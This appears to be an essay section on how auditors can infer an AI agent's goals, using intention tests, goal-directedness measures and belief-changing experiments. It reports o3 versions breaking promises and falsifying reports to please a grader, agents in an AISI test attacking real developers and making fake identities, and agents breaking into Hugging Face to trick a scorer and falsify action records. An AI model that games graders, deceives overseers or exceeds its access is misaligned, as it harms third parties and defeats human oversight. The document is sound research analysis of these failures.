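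An experiment with GPT-4, now a very old model, shows why playing a character makes an agent's goals hard to audit. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), the prompt told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". If the user suggested an apple for breakfast, GPT-4 kept hinting at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. If the user suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. GPT-4 clearly had the goal in some sense, but it came from one line of the prompt, and a different line would have given it a different goal. To learn about the system behind the role, an auditor has to change the role as well as the beliefs and see which goals remain. Even that may not be enough, since Kutasov and colleagues found that models answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" think.

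### Two tests of intention

In Sabre, a goal explains an action if the character believes some plan starting with that action would serve the goal. Ward and colleagues instead ask what the agent would do if the outcome were already assured. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intended to make them grow.

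To state this more exactly, let π be what the agent does, π′ something else it could have done, *U* its utility and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if, for some π′,

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* guaranteed to turn out as it would under π]

and no smaller set than *Y* would be enough. (The full definition also allows the guarantee to apply only in some circumstances.) The second requirement excludes side effects. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. With the money guaranteed, he has no reason to light the fire. Guaranteeing the destruction of the car as well adds nothing, so he didn't intend it.

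The tests give different results for an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Someone who watched the agent run right on such a level and applied the planner's test would accept either getting the coin or reaching the end of the level as its goal, because running right achieves both.

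Ward and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, and the agent still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing it the coin did not change its behavior, so the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course when the coin moved, so it passes the test.

A planner would also have trouble explaining the agent's behavior if it were shown the agent running on after it had the coin. In practice, though, Ward and colleagues' test requires someone to create that situation, whereas the planner's test can be satisfied with the ordinary levels.

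Their test can also go wrong, because an auditor who tries to change one belief can easily change several. GPT-4 translated a French text explaining how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew GPT-4's attention to what the text was about. A naive reading of the test would instead be that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user already knew how.

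Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test identifies an agent's real reasons if the agent always responds optimally to changes and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions only approximately, at best.

Other researchers measure *goal-directedness*, which is a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores a goal by how much it improves predictions of an agent's choices compared with random guessing. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two moves, only one of which serves the goal, and by the same amount each time. If the agent picks that move 90% of the time, the score is about 0.53 bits per choice. The score would be 1 if it always picked that move and 0 if it chose at random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) instead estimates how well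 each model could do on a task from its performance on the task's parts, then compares this with how well it actually did. Most models did not make full use of their abilities.

These measures can show how hard an agent pursues a goal that someone has already proposed. They don't distinguish between goals that predict the same moves, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level do in training.

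### A planted goal and one that grew

Auditors can rarely check their conclusions. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a game, arranged by Anthropic researchers, in which they could. The researchers used invented documents to teach a model that the programs that score its answers have 52 odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It went on to exploit the others too, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores and not just a set of habits.

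Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three with access to its internals and training data found the hidden goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result is encouraging, but the training data included documents about the odd preferences, and auditors can't expect such a direct clue when nobody planted the goal.

Højmark and colleagues used invented documents for a different purpose, to find out whether ordinary training had produced a similar goal. Their method works as follows:

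1. They generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership or the users, prefers the opposite.
2. They generate a second collection with the preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each collection. The documents describe only what the authorities want and never how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
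4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

Let *R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants not-*f*) be how often the model does *f* when it has learned that the grader *G* wants *f* and the other authority *D* wants the opposite. The basic measure is

*R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants not-*f*) − *R*(*G* wants not-*f*, *D* wants *f*)

and a positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

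The researchers added the second authority because of an early failure. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. An auditor who changed only the model's belief about the law would have thought that the model cared about European law.

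In the most important experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In each condition, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
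|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An auditor who tested only the late version that believed the grader was honest would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The growing effect was mostly specific to the grader. On coding style, the researchers also set the other authorities against one another, and the results of those conflicts changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the late version hadn't simply absorbed the documents better.

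They also tried the method on models whose goals they knew, because they had trained them to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They got a better check from a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, this model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model before that training.

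This is the best evidence so far that changing a model's beliefs can reveal a goal that doesn't show in its ordinary behaviour. But it comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they couldn't tell whether there was none or the documents had failed.

The method also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. By their test, the robot intends to stay on, but only so that it can fetch the coffee. A model that seeks approval to avoid being retrained would look the same to Højmark and colleagues as one that just likes approval, though the two could behave very differently once nobody was grading them.

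### Telling an agent that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. It had given them internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of them took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions, including attempts to put malicious code into a public software project and the creation of fake identities. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the project's developer rejected the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

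At first AISI didn't know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the agent thought the developer was an invented character, the attack was a mistake about the world, like Bill Bird's failure to notice his drowning friend. If it knew the developer was real, the fault was in its goals, as with the police who beat people for information.

*Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why the model attacked. One way to investigate this is to replay the scenario and tell the model that its target is a real, unrelated person. If it attacks less often, that would suggest it had been mistaken about the world, whereas no change would suggest a problem with its goals.

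Neither result would be conclusive, though. A model that kept attacking might not have believed the extra line, since a fictional test could also say that everyone in it is real. A model that stopped might have taken the line as a sign that it was being tested, and behaved well only for that reason.

Researchers could instil the belief through training documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, and then check that the model had adopted it. Smolin and Wilder's method of predicting some of a model's answers from others could help with the check.

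Whether the model was dishonest when it created fake identities also depends on what it believed. Someone who makes up an identity in what they think is a game isn't trying to deceive a real person.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) announces an in-depth analysis of the AISI incident and of others in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because a testing environment was misconfigured. Anthropic explains in its assessment of such incidents that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The testers had given Claude a false belief, much as Sheriff William did with Jack, so those break-ins are weaker evidence that Claude is willing to harm real people.

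### Two motives for one break-in

Someone with access to Mythos 5 could try such a replay. The independent evaluator METR could not when it investigated agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they sent one another.

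Each agent had to break into a practice target using one specified weakness and prove its success by submitting a secret code called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read a paper about the test and believed a scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. An investigator who assumed the agents knew this would find the attack baffling and might conclude that they enjoyed hacking for its own sake.

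METR considered two main motives. The agents might have wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, or to find solutions in private data. An AI system classified the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
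| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR also thought the scorer mattered more, partly because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. But it warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might study another's attempt to learn how the scorer had treated that attempt. METR hadn't had time to check the classifications carefully, and the AI system tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

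The two motives may not even be rival goals. An agent that wants to pass will look for the scorer's code if it believes that a trick is the only way, and for solutions if it believes that they exist. Different changes would separate different explanations:

| Change | Wants to pass and believes it must trick the scorer | Wants to pass and believes that solutions exist | Wants the other agents to pass |
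|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that nobody will check its actions | Submits the flag | Submits the flag | Tells the others |
| It receives the scorer's code | Stops the attack and works on the trick | Keeps looking for solutions | Shares the code |
| It learns that Hugging Face has no solutions | Keeps looking for the scorer's code | Stops the attack | Keeps going if the others need the scorer's code |

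An agent with two motives is harder to test. In an invented example, an agent values information about the scorer at 3 and a solution at 2, and subtracts 1 for breaking in. If it expects breaking in to provide both, breaking in is worth 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The agent still breaks in if it already has only the information, since staying out is then worth 3, or only the solution, since staying out is then worth 2. It stays out only if it already has both, which makes staying out worth 5. An auditor who supplied one thing at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a reason for breaking in. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this mistake because it allows a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together.

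The desire to help other agents raises a similar difficulty. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could benefit the group. But agents that had already seen a calculated flag thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". By contrast, the agent that had proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own part in it because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit. To find out how much the agents that expected disqualification cared about the others, an auditor would have to convince them that they still had something to lose.

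Nobody outside OpenAI could run these tests. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that METR could not question, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either.

### A proposed record for goal audits

A frame of commitment in IPOCL records who has a goal, which event produced it, and which actions serve it. An auditor could fill in a similar record for an AI agent, adding lines for beliefs and rival explanations. The format below is a proposal and not an established practice. Its last column applies the format to a typical agent in the Hugging Face attack.

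| Line in the record | Counterpart in a planner | Entry for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal it is, including the role the agent was given | The actor | A copy of the internal model, in the role of a hacker with a practice target |
| The goal | The goal of the frame | To pass the task |
| What produced the goal | The motivating step | The prompt set the task; what made the agent pursue a pass by forbidden means is unknown |
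| What the agent must believe for this to make sense | The state a Sabre character believes in | The permitted method can't work, and a scorer will check how it got the flag (the second belief is false) |
| Actions the goal explains | The other actions in the frame | Holding back the flag, trying to falsify the record of its actions, searching Hugging Face for the scorer's code |
| Actions it doesn't explain | Orphans | Leaving its plans to cheat visible in its written reasoning |
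| Rival explanations | Farrell and Ware's other candidates | It believed that solutions existed; it wanted to help the others |
| When the agent should give up | Cohen and Levesque's rule | When it has passed or believes it never will |
| A change that would separate the rivals | None | Give it the scorer's code |
| What happened when someone tried this | None | Nobody has |

The line for unexplained actions is useful here. An agent that expects a scorer to read everything should hide its reasoning as well as its actions, and METR was surprised that the agents showed no interest in hiding their reasoning. The agents may have believed that the scorer wouldn't look at it. METR suggests that they could have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries not to train on such reasoning. If so, the line about beliefs needs correcting.

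The rule for when an agent gives up also helps identify its goal. An agent that wanted to solve its task as instructed should have stopped once it was convinced the task was impossible. Many agents carried on, which fits the goal of passing much better.

The record works less well for many agents. A frame belongs to one character, but these agents passed assignments to one another, so one agent's action could be the event that gave another its goal. Investigators would need to link the agents' records, like those for Jafar and Aladdin. With 700 attackers, they would have to do much of this work with the kind of AI analysis that METR found unreliable.

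The line about what produced the goal is the weakest. A planner can link a goal to Jafar's order or the genie's threatening look, whereas much of an AI agent's motivation comes from training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. METR's own investigation did not cover those questions.

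OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model, so someone with permission could presumably still fill in the last line by restarting the model, giving it the scorer's code, and seeing whether it still attacks.
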